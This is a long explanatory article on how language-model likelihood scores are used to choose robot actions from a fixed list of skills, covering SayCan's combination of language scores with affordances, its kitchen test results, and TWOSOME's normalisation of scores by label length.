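# Choosing a Robot's Actions by Language-Model Likelihood, Compared with Generating Them

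## How can a language model's output become a robot's action?

A large language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of text. Since about 2022, researchers have used such models to choose what robots do, because text from the web contains everyday knowledge that would be tedious to program by hand, such as that people wipe up spills and keep milk in the fridge. But the model produces text, and the robot needs an action. An embodied agent (a robot, or a simulated body in a simulated world) can perform only a limited set of actions, and text can describe many that it can't perform.

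The usual example, from *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), is a one-armed mobile robot in a kitchen whose user says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that one language model, GPT-3, responded by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, while another, FLAN, apologised for the spill. Google's *Making robots more helpful with language* adds that a vacuum is probably a bad idea for a liquid and that the robot may be unable to pick one up. Both replies are ordinary text, but neither would clean up the spill.

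The robot has a stock of skills, which are short behaviours it can already carry out. Each skill has a text label, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". Ahn and colleagues drew up 551 of them, covering 17 objects. Each label has separate control software that moves the arm or the wheels without involving the language model. The model is used to get from the user's sentence to one label, then to the next, until the task is over. For the spill, a good sequence is "find a sponge", "pick up the sponge", "bring it to you", "done".

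### From tokens to the probability of an action

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The phrase "pick apple" becomes two of these tokens, numbers 5839 and 26163, according to Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) in *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions*.

The prompt is the text that the model receives. For a robot, the designer writes most of the prompt, which contains a few worked examples, perhaps a description of the scene, then the user's request and a lead-in such as "I would: 1." Given the prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. To generate text, software picks a token (either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the prompt and runs the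 model again.

The same numbers also give the probability of a whole label, with no picking at all. By the chain rule of probability, a label made of tokens *w₁* to *wₙ* has the probability

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid \text{prompt}) = P(w_1 \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(w_2 \mid \text{prompt}, w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

This product is the label's string probability. Multiplying many small probabilities soon gives a tiny number, so software usually adds their logarithms instead. The sum is the logarithm of the product, so it ranks labels in the same order. A log-probability is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean likelier text.

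Suppose the prompt ends in "I would: 1.", the robot has three skills, and each word is a single token. The probabilities below are invented, but the calculation follows the real procedure.

| Text | Token probabilities | String probability | Log-probability | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use a vacuum cleaner | 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 | 0.0480 | −3.04 | not on the list |
| find a sponge | 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.24 | 0.0060 | −5.12 | 92.3% |
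| open the drawer | 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.05 | 0.0003 | −8.11 | 4.6% |
| find an apple | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.20 | 0.0002 | −8.52 | 3.1% |

When generating text freely, this model is eight times as likely to produce the vacuum cleaner as the sponge. When the same model scores the three labels with the same prompt, the sponge ranks first by a wide margin. The result changes because the vacuum cleaner isn't one of the labels, not because the model has better information about the kitchen.

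The last column gives the action probabilities. TWOSOME, the method in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), computes them with a softmax. It divides the exponential of each candidate's log-probability by the sum of the exponentials for all candidates. With plain log-probabilities, this is the same as dividing each string's probability by the sum of the three, which is 0.0065 here.

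The three skills' probabilities sum to only 0.0065, so more than 99% of the model's probability lies on text that the robot cannot use. The 92.3% is the share of that small total that goes to finding a sponge. It doesn't estimate the chance that finding a sponge is right, because the shares would sum to one even if all three skills were useless. It also doesn't reflect whether there is a sponge in the room, which is why Ahn and colleagues multiply each skill's score by an affordance, an estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation.

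### Six routes

Scoring a list of possible actions is one way to connect a language model to a robot. The main alternatives differ in what the model outputs and in how they fail.

| Route | What the model returns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form generation, then parsing | Text or code in its own words | Software cannot interpret it, or the robot cannot do it |
| Generation, then matching to the nearest known skill | A phrase, which a second model compares with every label | The closest wording belongs to the wrong skill |
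| Picking a lettered option | One probability per letter | No option on the menu is right |
| Constrained decoding | Text built only from permitted tokens | The action is well formed and still senseless |
| Separate output layer | One number per action, no words | The layer is useless until someone trains it |
| Scoring every candidate | A probability for each label | The right action is missing from the list, or the list is too long to score quickly |

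In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) measured how often parsing can fail. They gave GPT-3 one example plan and asked it for plans for 88 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. Human judges rated 77.86% of its plans correct, compared with 70.05% of plans that people wrote in a restrictive interface, which probably lowered their score. But the simulator could run only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans. Some steps had the wrong form, such as "I first walk to the bedroom" where the simulator requires "walk to" and a place. "Microwave the chocolate milk" uses a verb the simulator lacks, and "open TV" should have been "switch on TV". A person would understand all of these steps, but each is an invalid action, meaning an output that the agent cannot execute or the software cannot interpret.

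Free generation has improved a lot since GPT-3 came out in 2020. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs, on simulated robots. The agents could send actions directly, write a control program or train a separate controller, but they were not set up to score a prepared list of actions. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of 456 hard tasks using only the robot's own sensors. Any case for scoring therefore has to compare it with current free generation, whose failures are no longer mainly grammatical.

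Huang and colleagues' own remedy was to match each phrase that GPT-3 wrote to one of the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows. A second language model turned each phrase and each step into a vector (a list of numbers that represents meaning), and the system chose the step whose vector was closest to the phrase's. It then added that step to the prompt before GPT-3 generated the next one. The share of plans that were executable rose from 7.79% to 73.05%, while the share that were correct fell from 77.86% to 66.13%. Matching accounts for only part of the gain in executability, since the full procedure also chose a more relevant example for the prompt. Without matching, 36.04% of plans were still executable.

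Huang and colleagues trace part of the fall in correctness to compound phrases such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which fit no single step. Another part came from plans that stopped too early, in some cases because VirtualHome has no action for what the task needs. Those missing actions are a limit of the list itself, so a system that scored the same 47,522 steps would have the same problem.

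Ahn and colleagues object that matching throws away the probabilities of the options. This is mostly fair. Huang and colleagues' procedure does score every allowed step, but it does so by taking the average log-probability of the phrase GPT-3 drafted and adding how close the step is to that phrase in meaning. The score therefore partly reflects how close "find a sponge" is to "use a vacuum cleaner", but the procedure never computes how likely the model was to put "find a sponge" next.

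Lettered options keep a probability for each choice. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". A second query asks which option is correct and takes the probability of each letter as the next token. Each answer is a single letter, so the length of an option's wording doesn't enter the calculation. But because the model writes the first four options itself, a step the robot can't carry out, such as using the vacuum cleaner, could well reappear among them.

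Constrained decoding intervenes earlier, while the model is generating, by blocking every token that would take the output outside the permitted set. With the three skills above, the model could not begin with "use". The version in *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) treats some constraint of this kind as typical for deployed agents. The constraint guarantees the form of the output but little else. In *ORDER* (2026), full grammar constraints made a small model's robot plans worse, and the plans compiled but did the wrong thing.

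Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Ctrl*, separate the two kinds of failure. A syntactic failure is a malformed action. A semantic failure is a well-formed action that cannot work, such as putting a plate into a closed dishwasher. On 100 household tasks, forcing correct syntax on a small model left the share of executable plans at 1%, where it had been before. Adding rules about what must be true before each action raised it to 100%. (Blocking tokens one at a time can also distort the model's probabilities, even among the actions it leaves open.)

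The designer can avoid words entirely by attaching a separate output layer, a small network with one output unit per action, and training it. Szot and colleagues tested this on a simulated house-tidying robot with 70 skills, and it succeeded on 42% of tasks. The same base model reached 51% when it was trained to generate the skills' names, with invalid tokens filtered out. This is probably because a name like "pick apple" already has meaning for a language model, whereas a new output unit has none. The names also did better than arbitrary digits, such as "5 3" for "pick apple", which supports this explanation.

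Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, chose scoring over generation or an added output layer. Their agent moved through a grid world using six text commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". Generation would have needed an improvised rule for replies that matched no command. An output layer would have needed the least computation, since one run of the model covers every action. Scoring needs a run for each action, but they preferred it because it uses only what the model already learned from text and works unchanged with any set of actions that have text labels. Six runs per step is manageable, but they still spread the work over several copies of the model, and a robot with hundreds of skills would need much more computation.

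### What "controllable" and "interpretable" would have to mean

Tan and colleagues write that TWOSOME is more controllable and interpretable than letting the model generate actions directly, because a change in the prompt shows up clearly as a change in the action probabilities. Ichter and Hausman made a similar case two years earlier, arguing that scoring limits the model to responses the designer selected in advance and lets a user see from the scores how the robot decided. Tan and colleagues' main experiments measure reward and task success, so testing their claim would require separate experiments and definitions of "controllable" and "interpretable."

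An agent is controllable, as the term is used here, if its designer can predictably bound and shift what it does. Bounding means naming in advance the actions that the agent will never take, and confirming this with a count of its actual steps. Shifting means editing the prompt, for example by adding that the user has already found a cloth, and correctly predicting which candidate actions will gain and lose probability. A designer may be able to do one without the other. Any working list of candidates rules out using the vacuum cleaner, but only a trial can show whether an edit moves the other probabilities in the intended direction.

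An agent is interpretable if an observer can see which options it weighed and what influenced their weights. Scoring produces a table of the options and their weights with almost no extra work, but the table doesn't show why the sponge received 92.3%. To look for a reason, an observer can change one thing in the prompt, keep the list of options the same, and compare the two sets of weights.

Free-form generation shares more of scoring's advantages than the claim suggests. A designer can limit its output with a parser that rejects everything off the list, though the robot will then sometimes stand still. An observer can run one prompt a hundred times and count the replies. The model can also write out its reasons, though they may not accurately explain the choice. For requests like a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, Ahn and colleagues had the model generate an explanation first, then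 scored the skills with that explanation in the prompt. The token probabilities behind generated text also shift with the prompt, just as the scores do. Scoring has a narrower advantage, which is that the options stay the same when someone edits the prompt and every option gets a number, including those the robot would almost never choose.

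## How does SayCan choose the next action?

Ahn and colleagues named their kitchen system SayCan after its two parts, the language model's scores for the skill labels ("Say") and the affordances ("Can").

### The loop

The procedure starts with the user's instruction, the robot's current state and the list of skills. Each pass chooses one skill:

1. The language model computes the string probability of every label, given the prompt, the instruction and the labels chosen so far.
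2. The affordance functions estimate, for every skill, the probability that it would succeed from the robot's current state.
3. The software multiplies the two numbers for each skill.
4. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, which changes its surroundings.
5. The software adds that skill's label to the prompt as the next numbered step, and the loop starts again. It ends when the winning label is "done".

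The prompt is written as a conversation and includes 17 worked examples. After the first pass, the prompt might end with "I would: 1. find a sponge, 2.", and the model scores every label as a possible second step.

In the main test, the list was much shorter than 551 labels. Ahn and colleagues left out skills such as knocking objects over, which is rarely part of a longer task, and opening drawers, which the robot did too unreliably. With 15 objects and five locations, the remaining skills (finding, picking up, putting down and going somewhere) come to roughly fifty labels.

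An online demonstration by Google Research gives the scores for several real requests. In one, a user has spilled an orange soda and wants something to clean it up with. On the first pass "find a sponge" scored 1.00 and "find an orange soda" 0.14, and the other labels on display scored 0.00. The winners after that were "pick up the sponge", "bring it to you", "put down the sponge" and "done". The top label has 1.00 on every pass, and the first pass adds up to more than one, so the demonstration evidently rescales the scores to make the best one equal 1.00. (It also uses the variant in which the model writes an explanation first.)

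The language model scores each action without receiving the robot's state. The affordance functions receive that state but not the instruction, so they give picking up a sponge the same score even when the user has asked for an apple. SayCan combines the two only by multiplying their scores.

SayCan also chooses one skill at a time rather than comparing whole plans, so it can't reject a promising first step that leads to a dead end three steps later. But choosing one skill at a time lets it use updated affordances at every step.

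### Why multiply?

The number the robot needs is the probability that a skill will make progress on the user's task. Write *i* for the instruction, *s* for the robot's state and *ℓ* for the skill's label. Any skill either succeeds or fails, so

$$P(\text{progress} \mid i,s,\ell) = P(\text{success} \mid s,\ell)\,P(\text{progress} \mid \text{success},i,s,\ell) + P(\text{failure} \mid s,\ell)\,P(\text{progress} \mid \text{failure},i,s,\ell)$$

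So far this assumes almost nothing, only that the user's wording has no effect on whether the arm can grasp a sponge. Ahn and colleagues then add two assumptions. The first is that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the second half of the sum. The second is that a successful skill makes progress with probability *P(ℓ | i)*, the language model's probability for the label as the next piece of text. This leaves

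$$P(\text{progress} \mid i,s,\ell) \propto P(\text{success} \mid s,\ell) \times P(\ell \mid i)$$

The sign in the middle means "is proportional to". An equals sign would be wrong because the string probabilities of the labels usually sum to far less than one (0.0065 in the three-skill example above). Dividing them all by their sum doesn't change which product is highest.

The assumption that a failed skill makes no progress is reasonable for most kitchen tasks, but it ignores damage. SayCan treats a failed grasp that knocks a glass off the counter the same as one that closes on empty air. The product does not favour a safe skill over a risky one with the same chance of success.

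The assumption about the language model is much more doubtful. *P(ℓ | i)* is the probability that a particular wording comes next, but the derivation needs the probability that the skill is the right one. One reason these differ is that an action can have many wordings, and the list contains only one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. Of the options, which are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle, only the whirlpool bath is sensible. But a language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so "whirlpool bath" can score lower than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A."

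A robot's skill labels have the same weakness. The language model splits probability among "pick up the coke can", "grab the coke" and every other phrasing, and a skill with an unusual label loses more probability than one with a common label. Ahn and colleagues warn that misspelling a label, or writing "a" where "an" belongs, can spoil its score.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition cannot change the choice if the total probability of all unlisted text is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. The three-skill example is far from meeting this condition, with 0.9935 on unlisted text and a gap of 0.0057. SayCan's 17 examples probably help by making the model more likely to follow the labels' format. But as the paper's title states, moving probability onto the listed answers doesn't reliably make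 the choice more accurate.

A second problem, which would remain even if every action had exactly one wording, is that the probability a model gives a label may not be the probability that the label is right. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text will give "heads" whatever probability it has in writing about coins. A model trained to answer correctly should put nearly all its probability on "heads", because that is the best guess on every toss. Neither number is 60%. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state its probability in words or figures instead. They aren't writing about robots, but their objection applies to SayCan, because SayCan uses the size of the scores as well as their order. If it chose by language score alone, a distortion that kept the labels in the same order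 wouldn't change the choice. But SayCan multiplies the language score by a feasibility score, so a language score that is ten times too high can cancel out a tenfold difference in feasibility.

### Where the affordances come from

In principle, each skill's affordance comes from a value function, which estimates a controller's expected reward from the current state. Ahn and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Each attempt received a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. With only those two rewards and no discount for slowness, the expected reward is the probability of success. For example, if seven in ten attempts from a certain position succeed, the average reward is 0.7.

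The value function is a neural network that takes the camera image, the skill's label and a possible movement of the robot, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The software searches for the movement with the highest number, and that number is the skill's value, *v*. Training took about 100 hours on 16 of Google's specialised chips. It used images from a simulated kitchen, altered to look more like real ones.

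The real arm follows a controller trained by imitation instead of the one this training produced, because Ahn and colleagues had more success with imitation. They used 68,000 demonstrations that people gave by remote control over 11 months, plus 12,000 successful attempts by the robots themselves. So the affordance for "pick up the sponge" describes how well one controller would do, but a different controller moves the arm. The affordance is therefore a stand-in for the success rate used in the derivation.

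The raw values also need rescaling. For picking up, the trained function generally bottoms out at about 0.2 when the skill is impossible and reaches about 0.5 when it succeeds. Ahn and colleagues therefore stretch that range to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{affordance}_{\text{pick}} = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{v-0.2}{0.3},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

After rescaling, the clamp replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. A value of 0.41 becomes 0.70, a value of 0.18 becomes 0, and a value of 0.55 becomes 1. The two limits used for rescaling were set by experiment, so an affordance of 0.70 doesn't mean that the robot succeeded in 70% of trials.

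The other skills in the main test use simpler rules.

| Skill | What moves the robot | Affordance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Controller trained by imitation | Rescaled value function |
| Find an object, go to a place | Conventional route planner, with all locations known in advance | Based on distance |
| Put down an object | Conventional motion planner | Always 1.0 |
| Done | Nothing | Always 0.1 |

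The printed formula for distance always equals 1, apparently because of a misprint. If the intended version falls evenly from 1 at the robot's position to 0 at 100 metres, the range Ahn and colleagues give, a table five metres away would still score 0.95, and everything in a kitchen would count as almost equally reachable. Picking up is the only skill whose affordance a learned model estimates from the camera image.

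Putting an object down gets an affordance of 1.0 because Ahn and colleagues found that the language model already places it after picking up. "Done" gets 0.1 so that the loop can end when no skill is feasible. To be chosen over a skill with an affordance of 1.0, "done" therefore needs a language score more than ten times as high. A separate rule blocks skills that the robot has already completed, such as going to the table when the robot is already in front of it. Without that rule, a pointless skill could keep a high affordance, because the derivation does not account for how the state affects a skill's usefulness.

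Affordances can come from an object detector instead of a value function learned through reinforcement learning. Ahn and colleagues also released a tabletop version of SayCan that works this way, with a simulated arm that moves blocks into bowls.

### One step with numbers

Suppose a user has spilled a drink, and the sponge is on a counter three metres away, out of the camera's view. The scores below are invented. Each language score is a label's share of the total across four labels, and the affordance for "find a sponge" assumes the corrected distance formula.

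| Label | Language score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.291 |
| put down the sponge | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| done | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The language model gives "pick up the sponge" twice the score of "find a sponge". But because no sponge is in view, the value function returns 0.21 for "pick up the sponge", which rescales to 0.033 and drops the skill to third place. The robot goes to find a sponge. "Pick up the sponge" would have needed about 29 times the language score of "find a sponge" to rank above it.

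The action with the second-highest score is putting down a sponge that the robot isn't holding. Its affordance is 1.0, the maximum, and only its low language score keeps SayCan from choosing it.

On the next pass, the robot is standing in front of the sponge, and the prompt contains "1. find a sponge". If the value for picking up the sponge has risen to 0.44, the affordance is 0.80, and multiplying it by a language score of 0.85 gives 0.68. The rule about completed skills blocks "find a sponge", so the robot picks the sponge up.

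### The test in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The robot worked in an office kitchen and in a mock kitchen built to match it, where it had also learned its skills. The researchers gave it 101 instructions in seven families, each meant to test something different. Three people judged whether each plan could fulfil the instruction, regardless of how the robot carried it out, and three people watched the robot and judged whether it completed the task. Two votes out of three counted as a success.

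| Family | Number | Example | Mock: plan | Mock: execution | Real: plan | Real: execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | Let go of the coke can | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Abstract nouns | 15 | Bring me a fruit | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Abstract verbs | 15 | Restock the rice chips on the far counter | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Structured language | 15 | Move the rice chips to the far counter | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
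| Embodiment | 11 | Put the coke on the counter, from various starting points | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced | 15 | My favorite drink is redbull, bring one | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Long-horizon | 15 | Throw away a spilled coke, then bring something to clean with | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| All | 101 | | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

When the robot moved to the real kitchen, its planning success rate fell by three percentage points and its execution success rate by 14, so the plans transferred better than the movements. The gap was clearest for instructions in structured language, where 93% of the plans were right in the real kitchen but the robot completed only 47% of the tasks.

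Each family is small, and in most of them a single instruction changes the rate by almost seven percentage points, so only the larger differences mean much. Abstract nouns and embodiment had lower planning rates than the long-horizon tasks, and abstract nouns tied with the long-horizon tasks on execution in the mock kitchen, although Ahn and colleagues describe the long-horizon tasks as the worst. They attribute the trouble with nouns to the number of choices, since there were 15 objects and five locations but only six verbs. The embodiment failures came mostly from wrong affordances.

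Most of the long-horizon failures came from stopping early, for example after bringing one object when the user had asked for two. These failures are surprising because "done" has a low affordance. If finding the second object had an affordance near 1, the language model must have scored "done" about ten times as high. SayCan also did poorly on requests with negation, such as a snack that isn't an apple, and on indirect descriptions, such as a drink with caffeine. Ahn and colleagues regard these as known weaknesses of the language models of the time.

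With FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had tuned to follow instructions, SayCan planned 70% of the tasks correctly in the mock kitchen and completed 61%. Using PaLM instead cut planning errors from 30% to 16% with the same robot and skills. The two models differ in size, data and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped. On long-horizon tasks, SayCan planned 73% correctly with PaLM and 47% with FLAN, but on embodiment tasks it planned 64% correctly with either model, as we would expect if the affordances limited performance on those tasks.

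Both the language model and the affordances contributed to SayCan's performance. When actions were chosen by PaLM's scores alone, without affordances, 67% of the plans were correct. Ahn and colleagues also removed the language model and passed the user's whole instruction to the imitation controller, which completed none of the 101 tasks. When they instead matched the instruction to the most similar known command, the robot completed 60% of the single-skill tasks and none of the others.

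### What SayCan left out, and what came next

SayCan adds each skill's label to the prompt after running it, whether or not the skill worked. If the gripper misses the sponge, SayCan still adds "2. pick up the sponge", and the most likely next label is "bring it to you". The robot may then drive to the user with nothing in its hand. The affordance for picking up the sponge may still be high, but the prompt contains no evidence that the step needs repeating.

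*Inner Monologue* (2022) measured how much this matters on the same type of robot in an office kitchen. When people deliberately made skills fail, SayCan completed 12.5% of simple manipulation tasks, none of the drawer tasks, and none of the tasks that combined driving with handling objects. Adding a line to the prompt about whether the last skill had succeeded raised these rates to 25%, 44.4% and 25%, respectively. The exact percentages are uncertain because the whole experiment had only 120 trials, but the rate rose in all three groups.

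The other weakness was the skills. A plan with eight steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works only 43% of the time. In a separate trial with drawers, Ahn and colleagues found that all 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only a third of them. *RT-1* (2022) kept SayCan's planner and changed the controller. The planning success rate on long tasks stayed at 87% with three different controllers. In a kitchen unlike the training one, however, the execution success rate was 0% with one controller, 13% with another and 67% with RT-1, a new model trained on more than 130,000 demonstrations. With RT-1, some plans were as long as 50 steps.

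The robots came from Everyday Robots, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet closed the subsidiary in early 2023 as part of a round of layoffs. Morris (2023), in *Alphabet's layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria*, reports that more than 100 robots were powered down. Part of the team and some of the technology moved to Google Research, according to Wessling (2023), in *Alphabet closes Everyday Robots among layoffs*.

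Several of SayCan's developers now work on Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, which also separate the planner from the controller. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that observes the room, works out the steps and passes them to a second model, which turns images and language into movement. The reasoning model also tracks progress and corrects course when a step fails, which SayCan's planner couldn't do. Tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Parada, a co-author of the SayCan paper, doesn't mention a list of labels to score. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents the planner as a model that coordinates software tools and teams of robots. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a further update to the movement model.

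## How can actions with labels of different length be compared?

SayCan's language score is the probability of the label's text, so it depends on the label's length as well as on how sensible the action is. Each additional token multiplies the score by a number below one. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a four-token label would score 0.0625 and an eight-token label 0.0039, sixteen times less. The lower score is correct as a probability of text, but the number of tokens in a label has no bearing on which action is better.

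*Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem outside robotics. A language model is used to choose which of four genetic analysis tools to run, and each of the 16 possible combinations has a code of 5 to 13 tokens. The shortest code means "run nothing", so raw scores are biased towards that option whatever the question is. SayCan's shortest label is "done", and the same bias may have contributed to its early stops, though this is a guess.

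One remedy is to give every action a label of about the same length, as Carta and colleagues nearly do with their six short commands. Tan and colleagues object that such labels are hard, and sometimes impossible, to write, so they correct the scores instead.

### Three scores

Let *P(a)* be the string probability of a candidate action's label, *N* its number of tokens and *W* its number of words. TWOSOME can use any of these scores:

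$$s_{\text{raw}}=\log P(a) \qquad s_{\text{token}}=\frac{\log P(a)}{N} \qquad s_{\text{word}}=\frac{\log P(a)}{W}$$

A softmax then turns the scores into action probabilities, as before. Dividing the logarithm by *N* is the same as taking the *N*th root of the probability, so the token version compares labels by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. A long label can therefore score higher than a short one if its tokens are more likely on average.

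Tan and colleagues prefer to count words rather than tokens because LLaMA can split a word into several tokens. For example, it splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". In their simulated kitchen, "ch" usually has a probability between 0 and 20%, and "op" then has a probability of 90 to 99%, since nothing else in the prompt begins with "ch". If "ch" has 5% and "op" has 99%, averaging over the two tokens gives "chop" the same score as a single token with a probability of 22%. A word that LLaMA keeps whole and gives 5% would stay at 5%. Counting words treats "chop" as one unit and leaves it at about 5%.

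Research on grammar supports them. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verbs that take two tokens with plural forms that take one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher average. *Back to Basics* (2026) is about training models to reason. It averages over only the roughly 20% of tokens with the least certain predictions, on the grounds that near-certain tokens dilute the signal.

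Normalizing by word count can make a ranking depend on where English puts spaces. In one of Tan and colleagues' household tasks, the options include "walk to the living room" and "walk to the bathroom", each five tokens long. The bathroom scores higher both raw (7.62% to 4.13%) and per token (20.11% to 17.78%). Per word, the living room scores higher (20.89% to 17.66%), only because "living room" has a space and "bathroom" doesn't. Dividing by the number of characters, which is common in tests of language models, would also put the living room first, because its name is longer.

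### One kitchen step by hand

The kitchen is a version of the game Overcooked. At one step the agent is holding an empty bowl, and its prompt asks for a dish of chopped tomato and lettuce. It has already chopped both. Serving the wrong thing costs it 0.1 points. LLaMA, before any training on the game, splits "serve the dish" into four tokens, whose probabilities multiply to

$$0.0296 \times 0.6442 \times 0.2104 \times 0.9106 \approx 0.0037$$

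"Put the lettuce in the bowl" has eight tokens and a string probability of about 0.00019. Tan and colleagues give the token probabilities and shares for all eight candidates.

| Candidate action | Tokens | Words | String probability, per 100,000 | Raw share | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| serve the dish | 4 | 3 | 365 | 89.67% | 13.23% | 11.43% |
| put the lettuce in the bowl | 8 | 6 | 19 | 4.68% | 18.44% | 17.80% |
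| put the bowl on the first cutting board | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1.99% | 18.89% | 22.85% |
| take the empty bowl | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1.89% | 8.09% | 6.95% |
| put the tomato in the bowl | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.90% | 15.01% | 13.52% |
| put the bowl on the second cutting board | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0.85% | 17.19% | 20.55% |
| put the onion in the bowl | 8 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.02% | 9.05% | 6.89% |
| chop nothing | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

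With raw scores, serving an empty bowl gets a share of nearly 90%. Normalising by words means dividing the logarithm of each label's probability by its number of words. For serving, −5.61 divided by three is −1.87, and for the lettuce, −8.56 divided by six is −1.43. The exponentials of these results are 0.154 and 0.240. Dividing them by 1.35, the sum of all eight exponentials, gives the published shares of 11.43% and 17.80%.

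The lettuce action now ranks above serving, but under both normalisations the top action is to put the bowl on the first cutting board. That label's string probability is low mainly because of one word, "first", which has a probability of 0.42%, and averaging spreads this penalty over eight words. In the run that Tan and colleagues illustrate, the agent's next action was to add the tomato, which ranks fourth under per-word normalisation.

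Word normalisation can also make a good ranking worse. Earlier in the same task, when the agent stands in front of an unchopped tomato, the best action is "chop the tomato". That action ranks first on raw scores (51.26%) and per token (22.09%), but per word it drops to fourth (15.57%), behind walking to the other cutting board. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores do well when the right actions happen to be short. Their better evidence for word normalisation comes from training, where it gave the steadiest learning.

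### What averaging does to the probabilities

Word normalisation flattens the distribution as well as reordering it. The largest of the eight shares falls from 89.67% to 22.85%, compared with 12.5% if all were equal. Two six-word labels keep their order, but if one is 64 times as likely as the other, its normalised score is only twice as high, because the sixth root of 64 is 2.

Flattening makes no difference if the software always takes the top action. In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each robot arm in a team takes whichever permitted action has the highest average log-probability per token.

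The choice between raw and per-word scores matters a great deal if the software picks actions at random in proportion to their shares. With raw scores, the agent would put the unwanted onion in the bowl once in several thousand draws. With per-word scores, it would do so about once in 15. Per-word scoring also raises the combined share of the useful actions, tomato and lettuce, from 5.6% to 31.3%. This variety helps an agent that is still learning, since it has to try an action to find out that it works, but in a finished robot, adding the onion is just a mistake.

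Because normalising by length flattens the language scores, it would also give affordances much more influence in SayCan, which multiplies the two. The designer may not intend this. On raw scores, putting the bowl on the first board is more than a hundred times as likely as adding the onion, so only a huge difference in affordance could reverse their order. Per word, the ratio is 3.3, so a much smaller difference would be enough.

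The normalised shares are also no longer the model's own probabilities. *CollabFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system where a language model assembles a team of AI agents one step at a time from a list of permitted steps, states this in a lemma. An action string's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Averaging them over *N* tokens amounts to taking the *N*th root of the string's probability, and these roots need not sum to one. For example, if two actions are each two tokens long and each have a probability of 1/2, their square roots are about 0.71 and sum to about 1.41. In the kitchen step, the word-normalised values summed to 1.35, although the eight labels together have only 0.4% of the model's probability.

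*CollabFlow* needs true probabilities because it trains the model to pick each team in proportion to its reward, using an equation that contains the probability of every step taken. Putting averages into that equation would train the model towards the wrong proportions. Rescaling the averages to sum to one gives a different but usable rule for choosing, provided that training uses that rule's probabilities. TWOSOME both draws actions from the rescaled values and trains them, so the lemma is not an objection to it.

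The same appendix shows how constrained decoding can give different results from scoring. Suppose the only permitted strings are "aa" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time. It then continues with "a" 10% of the time after "a", and 90% of the time after "b". Both strings have a probability of 0.09, so scoring gives each a 50% share. Constrained decoding blocks forbidden tokens, which forces the second letter to be "a" but doesn't change the probabilities for the first, so it produces "aa" 90% of the time.

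How much this matters in practice varies. When Liu and colleagues replaced free generation with picking the code that had the highest average score per token, the accuracy of the answers that followed fell from 52.62% to 51.84% for their own method and from 42.17% to 39.30% for a model trained on worked examples.

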